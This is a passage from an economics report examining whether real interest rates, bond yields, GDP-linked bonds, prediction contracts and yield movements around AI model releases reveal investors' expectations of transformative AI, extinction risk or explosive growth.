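The other way to profit, borrowing to spend now, works even if other investors never change their minds. In the earlier example of a 50% chance of extinction next year, anyone who can borrow at less than 100% interest should do so. Chow and colleagues recommend that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon consider borrowing to pay for AI safety research.

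For someone who borrows to consume, the 100% figure applies only to the first dollar. Each further dollar is worth less today and is more painful to repay if the world survives. Suppose someone earns $100,000 this year and next, values consumption as before, and can borrow at zero interest. With a 50% risk of extinction, they do best by borrowing about $33,000, which benefits them as much as consuming 6% more in both years. With a 20% risk, the best amount is only $11,000, and the benefit falls to about 0.6%. Many people would not bother, especially if they thought their estimate of the risk might be wrong. A philanthropist who funds safety research has a stronger reason to borrow, because the value of that research declines more slowly with each extra dollar.

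Few people can borrow for thirty years without collateral. Banks usually require repayment of unsecured personal loans within a few years and charge much higher interest than the government pays. A homeowner can take out a 30-year mortgage, but has to start repaying immediately. At 7% interest, the payments in the first ten years cover 57% of the loan's present value, so a borrower who correctly expected extinction in year ten would escape less than half of the debt.

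Governments and large companies can borrow for decades on much better terms, and the AI companies whose leaders expect transformative AI soon are borrowing heavily. But these companies are spending the money on data centres, which makes sense only if they expect to have a use for the profits.

Investors can therefore profit from expecting an extreme outcome, contrary to what the critics claim, but the critics are right that the incentive can be weak. If most savers expected extinction within ten years, they would want to save less and interest rates would rise. A small minority with that belief would have no good way to move rates, and a sudden catastrophe would leave them no time to profit from being right.

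### Whether property would survive

Investors may also doubt that anyone would honour their shares, bonds or bank deposits after transformative AI. Chow and colleagues consider it plausible that a government would nationalize, or at least try to nationalize, a company that developed it, to share the benefits more widely. The developers might also give their profits away. When the paper came out, OpenAI had committed to limiting its investors' profits, and some researchers had proposed that AI companies promise to donate any profits above a certain level.

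In the asset-pricing equation, extinction makes the discount factor *M* zero, while expropriation makes the payoff *Y* zero but leaves people who may still need money very badly. Yet a 1% yearly chance of either extinction or the government ceasing to honour its bonds would raise the yield on those bonds by about one percentage point, so nobody could distinguish the two risks from the yield alone.

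Each asset depends on somewhat different institutions. A share is valuable only if the law still lets owners collect profits. A Treasury bond requires a government that can raise taxes and is willing to pay its creditors. TIPS also depend on a meaningful price index, which would be hard to construct if most of what people bought in 2050 did not exist when the bond was sold. Before 1914 many Europeans bought Russian bonds because they correctly expected the country to industrialize, but they lost their money when the Bolsheviks refused to pay.

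However, there are reasons to expect property rights to last. Governments and companies need investors' money to build advanced AI, so they have an incentive to make credible promises that investors will keep their share. Many people who expect transformative AI soon are buying AI shares, as Aschenbrenner did, which suggests they think ownership will still matter.

Money might matter even more after transformative AI than before. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces workers and people with more capital gain at the expense of others. Households in the model accept lower returns on productive capital because being wealthy when the change comes has strategic value. If investors think this way, a dollar after transformative AI could be extremely valuable to them, and Thiel's argument would not apply.

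### Separating growth from extinction

Extinction and abundance both raise bond yields, but comparing two assets can help separate them. Andrews and Farboodi show that if two assets pay at the same date, the ratio of their prices does not depend on the chance that *M* is zero, because the possibility that money will have no value lowers both prices by the same proportion. They apply this comparison to Treasury and TIPS prices around the release of AI models.

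In the two-state example, the safe bond again pays 1 unit in both states, and the share pays 4 in the rich state and 1 in the poor state. The table adds a GDP-linked bond, which pays in proportion to the size of the economy, so it pays 10 units in the rich state and 1 in the poor state.

| News | Safe bond | Share | GDP-linked bond | Share price divided by safe bond price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
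| A 10% chance of extinction | 0.495 | 0.630 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| The chance of the rich state rises from 50% to 56% | 0.496 | 0.664 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

The safe bond's price falls by about 10% in both cases, but the ratio rises only on the news about growth. The ratio is therefore useful if investors expect growth that makes people richer without making money useless. It cannot distinguish extinction from complete abundance, because *M* is zero in both, so both drop out of the ratio. Real shares are also harder to interpret than the one in the table, because they pay dividends at many dates and their prices move on news about competition and nationalization.

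*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists some price differences that might indicate whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. If they expected it to go well, shares in companies that own or complement AI should rise, while shares in companies it could replace should fall. If they expected it to go badly, assets should fall generally, and enjoyable consumer goods might become more expensive as people tried to spend their wealth before they died or lost control of it. Comparing AI owners with the companies AI could replace seems reasonable, though an ordinary commercial success for AI would move their share prices in the same way. Consumer goods are a worse guide, because people who expect to be very rich also have a reason to spend more now.

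Land is another candidate. Chow and colleagues point out that its price could soar if AI replaced workers but could not replace land. But higher interest rates would push the price down, so an observer would again need to compare it with the price of a second asset, such as a very long bond.

### GDP-linked bonds

Chow and colleagues would like markets in instruments that measure long-term growth directly, including GDP-linked bonds. The GDP-linked bond is unusual in the table because its price doesn't change when investors expect more growth, but falls by exactly the chance of extinction. A person with ten times the consumption values each unit one tenth as much, but the bond pays ten times as many units, so the two effects cancel. They would still cancel if the economy grew a thousandfold, so the bond's price could distinguish extinction risk even from very great abundance.

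This works only when *σ*, which measures how strongly people want to smooth consumption, is 1. If *σ* is 2, the GDP-linked bond starts at 0.55 instead of 1.00, and news of faster growth lowers its price too, because the larger payment no longer makes up for the lower value of each unit. Economists who disagree about *σ* would therefore disagree about whether a fall in the price meant more growth or more danger.

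GDP-linked securities also have practical problems. Their payments depend on a statistic that the borrowing government calculates itself. Argentina issued such securities in 2005 and later lost a court case in London over how it had calculated the payments. Bondholders' consumption might also grow much more slowly than GDP if a few AI companies took most of the gains.

### Dated prediction contracts

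A prediction contract could pay $1 in 2035 if transformative AI has arrived by then. A price of 20 cents would imply a 20% probability, the usual reading in prediction markets, only if a dollar were worth the same with transformative AI as without it.

Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2035, and let *m* be the average value of a dollar if it does, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. As a fraction of the price of a safe dollar paid on the same day, the contract costs

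$$q = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

Suppose investors put the chance of transformative AI at 20%. If it arrives, they expect a 15% chance of extinction, which makes the dollar worthless, and an 85% chance that everyone will be three times as rich, which makes it worth a third as much. Then *m* is 0.85/3, or about 0.28, and the contract costs 6.6 cents. An observer who took the price literally would think that investors put the chance at 7%, about a third of what they believed.

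The table gives the price for other values of *m*.

| Value of a dollar after transformative AI (*m*) | Price if the chance is 10% | Price if the chance is 20% | Price if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 cents | 33 cents | 67 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents | 20 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.28 | 3 cents | 7 cents | 22 cents |
| 0.1 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 9 cents |

The first row applies to people who expect AI to take their jobs and leave them poorer. They would pay more for the contract than the probability alone justifies, because it insures them against that loss. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who is trading. Correcting it requires knowing how much those people would value money after transformative AI, which is one of the things the price was meant to show.

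An earlier trigger would reduce the bias. If the contract paid when US growth first exceeded 6% in a year, people would be only slightly richer than usual when they received the money. With *m* at about 0.95, a contract with a 20% chance of paying $1 would cost 19 cents. But its price would reflect the chance of a boom, which might stop well short of transformative AI. It would also miss a catastrophe that came without a boom.

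Long contracts also tie up money. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar in nine years is worth 64 cents today. If two traders both believe the chance is 20% and *m* is 1, each will pay up to 13 cents for a "yes" contract and 52 cents for a "no" contract. But the two contracts must cost $1 together, because exactly one of them will pay out. At any "yes" price between 13 and 48 cents, neither trader wants to buy either contract, so the quoted price could stay almost anywhere in that range. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on traders' deposits.

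It would be harder to agree on when transformative AI had arrived. Nvidia's chief executive has already declared that artificial general intelligence exists, although AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. A contract based on an official growth figure would avoid most such disputes.

### Very long bonds and leases

Beliefs about AI would affect the prices of very long bonds more than those of shorter ones, but other factors affect those prices too. A 1% yearly chance of transformative AI lowers the price of a single payment due in 30 years by about 26%, and of one due in 100 years by about 63%. In early 2023, according to Chow and colleagues, an Austrian 100-year bond yielded less than 3% before subtracting inflation. A yield that low is hard to reconcile with investors expecting even a modest yearly chance of transformative AI. But the pension funds and insurers that need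 very long bonds may accept a low yield whatever they think about AI.

Property leases run even longer. If two similar flats have 99 and 999 years left on their leases, the difference in price is what buyers will pay for ownership from the 2120s onwards. Someone who was certain that AI would end either humanity or private property this century should pay nothing extra for the longer lease. Chow and colleagues report that research on such contracts finds surprisingly low discount rates, certainly below 10%, for periods of up to 1,000 years. Buyers evidently expect their property rights to last, but they may never have thought about AI, and an investor who has thought about it cannot sell the flat short to correct the price.

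## Whether expecting faster growth must raise interest rates

A low real interest rate is evidence against transformative AI only if investors who expected AI to make people rich would demand a higher rate. Chow and colleagues argue that they would and have tested the link between growth and interest rates on historical data. Other economists accept that AI could bring very fast growth but have built models in which the safe interest rate falls anyway.

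### Growth and real rates in the historical record

The simplest test uses inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Chow and colleagues compare the 10-, 15- or 20-year real yield on the last trading day of each year with the country's growth over the same 10, 15 or 20 years. Faster growth tended to follow higher yields.

These bonds are too new for the comparison to settle much. The British data begin in 1985, the Canadian in 1991, the Australian in 1995 and the American in 1999. The growth figures end in 2022, so 2002 is the last year with a full 20-year follow-up, and the four countries provide at most 42 observations. Most of these overlap, since a 20-year period starting in 1995 shares 19 years with one starting in 1996. Real yields and growth both fell in these countries over the period, so the correlation may reflect a single slowdown with a common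 cause. Chow and colleagues call this evidence "merely correlational".

Their other tests are more careful. One compares changes in forecasters' long-term growth expectations with changes in real rates, which removes permanent differences between countries. Another uses bursts of valuable patents. Economists infer a patent's value from how much the company's share price rises when it receives the patent. Such a burst gives people a reason, largely unrelated to central bank policy, to expect growth. To cover more countries, Chow and colleagues also estimate real rates by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation expectations from ordinary bond yields, using surveys from 89 countries over 30 years. They report that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates in all of these tests.

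Earlier studies mostly found a weak or negative link between growth and real interest rates. Lunsford and West (2019), using American data going back to 1890, did not find that real rates were higher when productivity grew faster. Rogoff and colleagues (2024) examined seven centuries of long-term rates and concluded that productivity did not convincingly explain them. Hamilton and colleagues (2016) found only a loose relationship between growth and rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the results differ because Chow and colleagues use medium-term real rates, while the earlier studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

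Estimates of real interest rates depend heavily on how expected inflation is measured. In 1980 a 10-year US Treasury bond yielded about 11%, and prices had risen by about 13% in a year. A researcher who assumes that lenders expected that inflation to continue will calculate a real rate of −2%. If lenders expected inflation to average 8% over the decade, the real rate was 3%. An error of five points easily hides the effect of one or two points of growth. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Rogoff and colleagues, who did study long-term rates but had no surveys of expected inflation for most of the seven centuries they covered.

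Cross-country studies face a further difficulty because investors can lend abroad. At the 2025 Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, Adrien Auclert and three other economists presented a study of what determines the long-run real rate. Silicon Continent's *r without g* uses their framework to argue that fast global growth from AI could raise interest rates everywhere, even in Europe if it were slow to adopt AI. If real rates depend mainly on global growth, comparisons between countries will find only a weak link between growth and rates, even when global growth has a strong effect.

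The American productivity boom of the 1990s also supports the link between growth and interest rates. Output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7% (Klein 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Rates*). The 10-year TIPS yielded about 4% in 2000, a percentage point more than in December 2026. Klein infers that real rates in August 2026 were lower than they would have been during a similar boom. This is only one episode, but it is the closest recent case of a new technology raising growth across a rich economy.

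The evidence from Chow and colleagues seems better than the older evidence for judging bond yields in 2026, because it measures real rates more directly and over the right horizon. But it covers much less history, and none of that history includes explosive growth.

### From ordinary growth to explosive growth

The amount of extrapolation needed depends on the growth forecast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly but to affect GDP only after long delays. Many countries have experienced growth of 4.5%, which by Halperin's rule of thumb would raise real interest rates by a little under three percentage points. Applying the same rule to 30% growth requires extrapolating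 from differences of a few percentage points between countries to a difference of 28 points.

China is weak evidence about how fast growth affects interest rates in a free market. Its economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades while savers often earned almost nothing after inflation, but the government held down the interest that banks paid and made it hard to move money abroad.

The growth in these data mostly reached workers, which is a bigger problem than the size of the numbers. Productivity and wages rose together, if unevenly, so people buying bonds could usually expect to get richer along with everyone else. If AI replaces workers, wages and GDP could move in opposite directions, and regressions on data from the past few decades can't show how interest rates would respond.

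### Workers who buy bonds and owners who buy shares

The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled such a split in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI lowers bond yields modestly at every maturity, even if companies adopt it very quickly.

According to passages in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on wages and have no access to risky markets save more in a "desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can only put these savings into safe assets, so the safe rate falls, while the risk premium on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The safe rate falls even though total consumption grows fast, because these wage earners determine the price of safe bonds and their own consumption does not grow fast.

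A simple example, made up for this report and leaving out risk, shows what this result depends on. Suppose total consumption is 100 units today, of which workers consume 60 and owners 40. Over thirty years, AI raises the total to 1,000, or about 8% growth a year, but wages fall to 45 and owners' income rises to 955. People value consumption as in the two-state example, with no impatience. Workers can prepare for lower wages only by lending to owners.

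If owners cannot borrow, workers have nobody to lend to. Workers expect their consumption to fall from 60 to 45, so they value a unit of consumption in thirty years at 60/45, or 1.33 units today. At that price, a safe bond yields about −1% a year, even though the economy is growing by 8%.

Now let owners borrow an amount *L* today. Workers then consume 60 − *L* now and 45 + *L*/*V* later, where *V* is the price of the bond. The price at which workers are willing to lend exactly this much is the ratio of their consumption now to their consumption later, which works out as

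$$V = \frac{60 - 2L}{45}$$

| Amount owners borrow today | Price of the safe bond | Yield | Workers' consumption in thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.0% | 45 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.4% | 56 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 2.7% | 90 |
| 27.75 (all they want) | 0.10 | 8.0% | 323 |

In the last row, who gets the gains from AI does not affect the interest rate. The owners expect to be so rich that they keep borrowing until the rate reaches 8%, the same rate as if everybody's income had grown tenfold. Unequal gains therefore lower the safe rate only if something also stops the owners from borrowing against their future wealth.

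Lenders might stop owners from borrowing, because profits that an AI company may earn in the 2040s are poor collateral. JPMorgan withdrew its lending to Aschenbrenner's fund after one bad month. Owners might also choose not to borrow because their own wealth is so uncertain. In Maresca's model, the risk premium is over 20%, so anyone who could borrow at nearly zero interest and buy shares would expect to gain more than 20 cents a year on each borrowed dollar. The owners in the model must therefore either face limits on borrowing or consider shares extremely risky.

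However, owners don't have to take out personal loans for this. A company that sells bonds to build data centres is borrowing on behalf of its shareholders, and AI companies have sold a lot of bonds. A government that borrows to cut taxes or raise spending absorbs workers' savings in much the same way. Chow and colleagues also think that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, who in Maresca's model have the most reason to borrow.

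However, workers could move interest rates even though they own few bonds now. Wages are roughly half of GDP, so if workers saved another tenth of their wages, total saving would rise by about 5% of GDP. They might do so even if they expected the average wage to rise. Suppose AI doubles the wages of 80% of workers but cuts those of the other 20% by three quarters, and nobody knows in advance who will lose. The average wage rises by 65%, but a worker who cannot insure against a wage cut would pay 1.20 for a bond that pays 1 in thirty years, a yield of −0.6% a year. The bond manager PIMCO similarly suggests in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* that people at risk of losing their jobs to AI may save more and buy safe assets.

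Share prices offer a rough check on whether investors already hold the beliefs in Maresca's model. With a safe rate near zero and a premium of over 20%, shares must return more than 20% a year. In May 2026, dividends and share buybacks together came to about 2.5% of the price of large American companies, so those payments would have to grow by about 18% a year. If the economy grew at 11%, profits would nearly double as a share of GDP every ten years. That could happen for a while as income moved from workers to owners, but not for long. This is evidence only against investors being fairly sure of this future, because those who gave it a small chance would require a much smaller premium.

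### Rich households that keep saving

The safe rate could also fall because the owners themselves save more as they get richer. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and a separate group owns all the capital. The owners enjoy being wealthy as well as consuming, so their spending rises more slowly than their wealth. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

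$$R = \frac{\rho}{1 + \theta W}$$

where *ρ* is impatience, *W* is the owners' wealth, and *θ* (theta) measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. With impatience of 4% and a starting rate of 3%, the rate falls to 2% if the owners' wealth triples and to 1% if it grows ninefold.

In an ordinary economy, each extra machine earns less than the last, which limits how much wealth owners can accumulate. AI equipment weakens this limit because it does the work of people. A company that adds AI is in effect adding workers, so the return on its other machines holds up until the company runs short of something else, such as data or computing power. The economy can therefore settle into either of two states, one with little AI, less wealth and a high interest rate, and one with a lot of AI, great wealth and a low interest rate.

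During the boom, high share prices encourage companies to invest, which uses resources that people would otherwise consume. Consumption then catches up, and its fast growth keeps interest rates high. Rates fall sharply only later, when the owners have become much richer. In Caballero's newest version, optimism raises the real rate while companies are building, and workers end up with higher wages than before.

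A 30-year bond covers both stages, so its yield depends on how long the boom lasts. Suppose the short-term real rate would be 3% without AI, but with AI is 4% during the boom and 1.5% afterwards. If the boom lasts ten years, the average over thirty years is 2.3%, which is below the 3% without AI. If it lasts twenty years, the average is 3.2%.

There is decent evidence that rich people save a larger share of their income. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) used American tax records from 1963 to 2019 and found that saving by the top 1% has surged since the 1980s. Much of it financed middle-class borrowing before 2008 and federal debt afterwards. In a related study, Straub and colleagues compared people of similar ages and found that the top tenth of earners saved 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than everyone else, according to Harvard Magazine's *The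 Saving Glut of the Rich*.

Based on these figures, the effect may be moderate. If AI moved 10% of national income from workers to owners, and owners saved 15 percentage points more of it than workers would have, total saving would rise by about 1.5% of national income. That would probably lower interest rates somewhat, but it is less than a third of the extra saving from frightened workers in the earlier calculation.

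Caballero's model is also a poor guide to explosive growth, because growth stops once the economy has settled at its higher level. While consumption is still growing, the interest rate follows

$$R = \rho + g_c - \theta c$$

where *c* is the owners' consumption and *g*<sub>c</sub> is its growth rate. With the numbers above, the last term starts at only one percentage point. If the owners' consumption grew by 30% a year, the equation would give very high interest rates at first, and the last term would need over twelve years to become large enough to cancel the growth. Caballero presents the model as a "possibility argument" about why high share prices and heavy investment can go together, and makes no claim that the economy of 2026 fits it.

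### Goods that do not exist yet

All these calculations assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (January 2025) quotes the writer Nicholas Decker, who disputes this. He argues that growth gives people better and entirely new goods as well as more of what they already buy. If future goods are good enough, a dollar will bring more satisfaction later than now, so people who expect this should save more. Decker concludes that falling interest rates could signal the arrival of AGI. The economist Philip Trammell has also studied how new products affect the value of extra consumption. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues discuss such models in an appendix.

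A simple version of the argument assumes that people spread their spending evenly over all the kinds of goods that exist. The value of an extra unit then depends on how much they already consume of each good. Someone with ten times the consumption and the same goods values an extra unit one tenth as much, as before. But if there are also ten times as many kinds of goods, that person has no more of each good than today and values an extra unit just as highly. The real interest rate becomes

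$$r = \rho + g - n$$

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of kinds of goods. If AI invents goods as fast as it raises consumption, growth has no effect on interest rates at all.

The argument is stronger for new goods than for improved versions of old ones. Decker's example is television, which has become cheaper and better. When a television improves but its price stays the same, statistical agencies try to count the improvement as a fall in prices. To the extent that they succeed, the improvement is already part of measured growth, and it lowers inflation and nominal interest rates instead of real ones. A treatment that added twenty healthy years to people's lives would be a much stronger reason to save, because no amount of money can buy one today.

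The past century also brought new goods, however, such as antibiotics, air travel and the internet. Whatever effect they had on saving is already part of the historical link between growth and interest rates. That link would disappear only if AI brought more new goods for each point of growth than earlier technologies did. Savers would also have to expect those goods before they existed, but few people in 1990 are likely to have saved for a smartphone. The argument also does not apply if people fear extinction, since they would not be alive to use the new goods.

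### Uncertainty and disasters that people survive

People save more when they are less sure of the future, even if they expect to be just as rich on average. The table shows how large this effect can be, using the same assumptions about the value of money as the two-state example. The figures are this report's own.

| Consumption in thirty years, compared with today | Price of a safe bond | Yield |
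|---|---|---|
| 5.5 times, for certain | 0.18 | 5.8% |
| 1 or 10 times, equally likely | 0.55 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 or 10.5 times, equally likely | 1.05 | −0.2% |
| 10 times (90%), or extinction (10%) | 0.09 | 8.4% |
| 10 times (90%), or a tenth of today's (10%) | 1.09 | −0.3% |

Average consumption is 5.5 times today's in each of the first three rows, but the yield falls by six percentage points as the future becomes less certain, because the bond's price depends mostly on the poor outcome.

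The last two rows differ only in whether anyone survives the catastrophe. A 10% chance of extinction raises the yield slightly above the 8% it would be if tenfold growth were certain. A 10% chance of a disaster that leaves people with a tenth of today's consumption cancels the effect of the growth, because each survivor would value a unit of consumption ten times as much as people do now. Economists have used such rare disasters to explain why safe interest rates are low and share returns are high. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

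This works only if the bond pays out in the disaster. A war or engineered pandemic bad enough to cut consumption by 90% might also leave the US government unable to pay. If investors expect a default in that case, the bond in the last row is worth no more than the one in the row above. Treasury bonds are more likely to keep paying in a milder disaster, such as a long depression after AI disrupts the banks, but people would value those payments much less.

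Uncertainty is also why fast growth barely raises the safe rate in Wachter and Wachter's model, which treats dislike of risk separately from the wish to smooth consumption. At the value they chose for smoothing, growth alone would raise the interest rate by several percentage points. But people also save as a precaution because they don't know how many productivity booms will come or when, and this saving offsets most of the increase. The non-profit Windfall Trust points out that the model covers only the upside of AI. Adding the risk of a disaster that people survive would lower the safe rate, while adding the risk of extinction would raise it.

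### Investment and the race for ownership

Extra saving may not lower interest rates if companies increase their borrowing by the same amount to build data centres, power stations and robots. The economist Tyler Cowen compares the arrival of AGI to billions of potential workers joining the world economy at roughly the same time. He thinks it could plausibly raise investment by 5% or more of US GDP over a fairly short period, while ageing societies spend down their savings.

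Part of this increase has already happened. According to Wachter and Wachter, capital spending by the five largest builders has quadrupled as a share of US GDP since 2022. Caballero cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American data-centre projects will take about 2.8% of GDP a year from 2026 to 2032. Spending on railways averaged 2.4% of GDP during their construction boom, and spending on the interstate highways averaged 1.6%.

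If workers saved another tenth of their wages, the extra saving would roughly match an extra 5% of GDP in investment. The two could quite possibly cancel, leaving real rates unchanged while AI transformed the economy. But companies are investing now, while most workers have not yet lost any wages to AI, so the upward pressure on rates may well come first.

An earlier model by Maresca, from 2025, reaches the opposite result from the one above: fear of losing wages raises interest rates. It assumes that AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives and that households divide the new AI labour in proportion to the capital they own, so someone 10% richer than average gets 10% more of it. Households cannot increase the total, so they compete for a larger share. Growth jumps to 30% a year. With arrival dates based on Cotra's forecasts or those of the forecasting site Metaculus, one-year interest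 rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

A rough calculation shows where such high rates come from. Suppose a household owns $500,000 of capital and expects its share of AI labour to be worth $2 million. Another $1,000 of capital would make it 0.2% richer and bring it 0.2% more AI labour, worth $4,000. If there is a 3% chance that AI arrives this year, the extra $1,000 brings an expected $120, or 12%, on top of its normal return. The true benefit is somewhat smaller, because an extra dollar will matter less to people once AI has made them richer.

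A household that lends its $1,000 instead gives up this benefit, so borrowers have to offer about 12% more interest to attract the money. Meanwhile, the extra saving lowers the ordinary return on machines and buildings. Because every household saves more, none gets ahead of the others, even though all of them have cut their spending.

The high interest rate depends on Maresca's assumption that only capital, not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If people could keep their wealth in Treasury bonds and exchange them for AI shares just before AI took over, bonds would be almost as good a way to secure that share, and lenders would need little extra interest. The race to accumulate wealth would then push the interest rate down along with other returns. Share prices would probably rise too fast for anyone to make that exchange cheaply, which gives some support to Maresca's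 assumption.

The two models differ mostly in whether workers can buy shares. If they can, demand for shares is so strong that bonds must pay much more interest to attract buyers; otherwise workers buy bonds, and the safe rate falls. Blockworks reports Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". The United States is somewhere between the two, because most Americans own some shares, often through a pension, but the poorer half of households own only about 1% of shares by value.

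The 10-year TIPS yielded 2.95% in December 2026, so the bond market shows nothing like the race for capital in the 2025 model. Households in general evidently do not both accept Cotra's timelines and believe that their share of the income from AI will depend on the capital they own when it arrives. They may doubt the timelines or the importance of owning capital.

In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, nearly 60% of economists said that AI's effect on the neutral real rate would be negligible, according to Robeco's *Divergent*. They may expect little extra growth, or they may expect upward and downward forces on the rate to cancel out. Low growth expectations are probably the more common reason, but not the only one. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 64% of European economists thought AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% over the next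 decade, though many said they expected a smaller increase.

### When a low rate rules out fast growth

The inference from low real interest rates to a late arrival of advanced AI holds if the people who buy safe bonds expect to share in the growth. Ordinary wage growth is enough. In the example with workers and owners, wages fall by a quarter over thirty years. If wages doubled instead, the safe bond would yield 2.3% even if owners could not borrow at all, and if wages grew tenfold, it would yield 8%. The inference also holds when wages fall, if owners are able and willing to borrow heavily against their future wealth.

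In either case, investors must also think AI is unlikely to leave them alive but much poorer. This condition may be the hardest to meet, because a 10% chance of a severe enough disaster can cancel the effect of tenfold growth, and many people who expect transformative AI soon also think it could go badly wrong. It matters less for people who fear only extinction, since that fear raises interest rates in nearly every model. New goods would also have to arrive no faster, relative to growth, than in the past. And the rich would have to keep spending much of what they gain, although with growth of 30% a year, even owners like those in Caballero's model would not hold rates down for the first decade.

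Very strong investment demand could raise real interest rates even if some of these conditions failed, but only if companies borrowed to fund the investment or investors sold bonds to buy the companies' shares. Otherwise the high returns would stay with shareholders, and people who could buy only safe assets would still accept low rates.

A low real rate is therefore good evidence that bond investors do not expect explosive growth that they are fairly sure will reach most people. It is weaker evidence that they do not expect growth that goes mainly to shareholders, even without an extreme assumption about borrowing. In the example, if owners borrowed 20 units, nearly three quarters of what they wanted, the safe bond would yield 2.7% while the economy grew by 8% a year. The actual 30-year real rate was 2.66% in April 2026.

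## What bond yields do when new AI models are released

The level of real interest rates is hard to interpret because nobody knows what it would be if investors expected nothing from AI. Changes in rates are easier to interpret when they coincide with news about AI. Bond yields move every day for dozens of reasons, so a fall on the day OpenAI releases a model may have nothing to do with the release. But over many releases the unrelated news should roughly cancel out, and a consistent movement in one direction would suggest that investors were revising their view of AI. Economists call this kind of comparison an event study.

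The main event study of AI and government bonds is by Andrews and Farboodi. In the July 2026 version, they find that long-term yields fall around major AI model releases, especially those after which forecasters expected advanced AI sooner. The simple theory predicts the opposite, that yields should rise if advanced AI is closer than investors thought.

### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi study Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these developers' models were most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between two models' answers. The sample covers major updates to each company's main series of models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This gives 31 releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

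For each release, they measure how yields changed from 30 trading days before it to 30 trading days after, about six weeks on either side. They also try a window of 15 trading days on either side. The windows start before the release because some people see new models early. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Average yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and appeared in both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS.

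Some summaries, including MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, wrongly report that bond prices fell along with yields. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so investors were paying more for government bonds around these releases. A fall of ten basis points in the yield of a 30-year Treasury raises its price by about 1.5%.

In 2025 the releases came so close together that their windows overlap. For example, 8 August was three trading days after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and one day after that of GPT-5. A simple average would count that day's change in yields twice. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression, like the one in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), that treats each day's change as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. The regression estimates how much yields typically move one day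 after a release, two days after, and so on. The sum of these movements is the total change over the window.

This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. The assumption matters a lot because the windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, but only about 760 trading days separate the first release from the last. The average day therefore falls in more than two windows, and only about 15 weeks in three years fall outside all of them.

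### Whether chance could explain the fall

Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to check whether yields would have fallen this much anyway. In the permutation test, they pick 30 trading days at random, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, measure how yields changed around those days, and repeat the process 5,000 times. If yields fell more around the real release dates than around nearly all the random sets of dates, chance is a poor explanation for the fall.

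Random dates are more evenly spread than real releases, which tend to come in clusters, perhaps because companies respond to each other. The time-shift test therefore keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield history forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so the test excludes releases after 7 July 2025, leaving 22 of the 30 dates.

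Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no effect on yields. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Because Andrews and Farboodi examine twelve bonds, one could easily look significant by chance, so they also calculate p-values that correct for this.

When they pool all 30 dates, the corrected p-value from the permutation test is 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.132 for the 30-day window. The time-shift test gives 0.080 and 0.150. The fall is therefore significant at the 5% level in only one of the four cases, and not with the 30-day window, their main specification. They note that anyone who wants a single p-value for both windows should double the smaller one, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test.

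The longer window probably does worse because it contains more unrelated news. Suppose the 10-year yield moves by about 6 basis points on an ordinary day. Chance alone would then typically move it by 33 basis points over 30 trading days and by 46 over 60. Averaging 30 separate windows would reduce the typical error to 6 basis points for 30-day windows and 8.5 for 60-day windows. A fall of about 10 basis points is larger than that, but not by enough to rule out chance.

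### Releases that brought forecasts forward

Some new models are disappointing, and investors should react differently to those. Andrews and Farboodi separate good news from bad using Metaculus, whose users predict when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots, and do well on tests of knowledge. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

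Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward.

| Releases | Test | Corrected p-value, 15-day window | Corrected p-value, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

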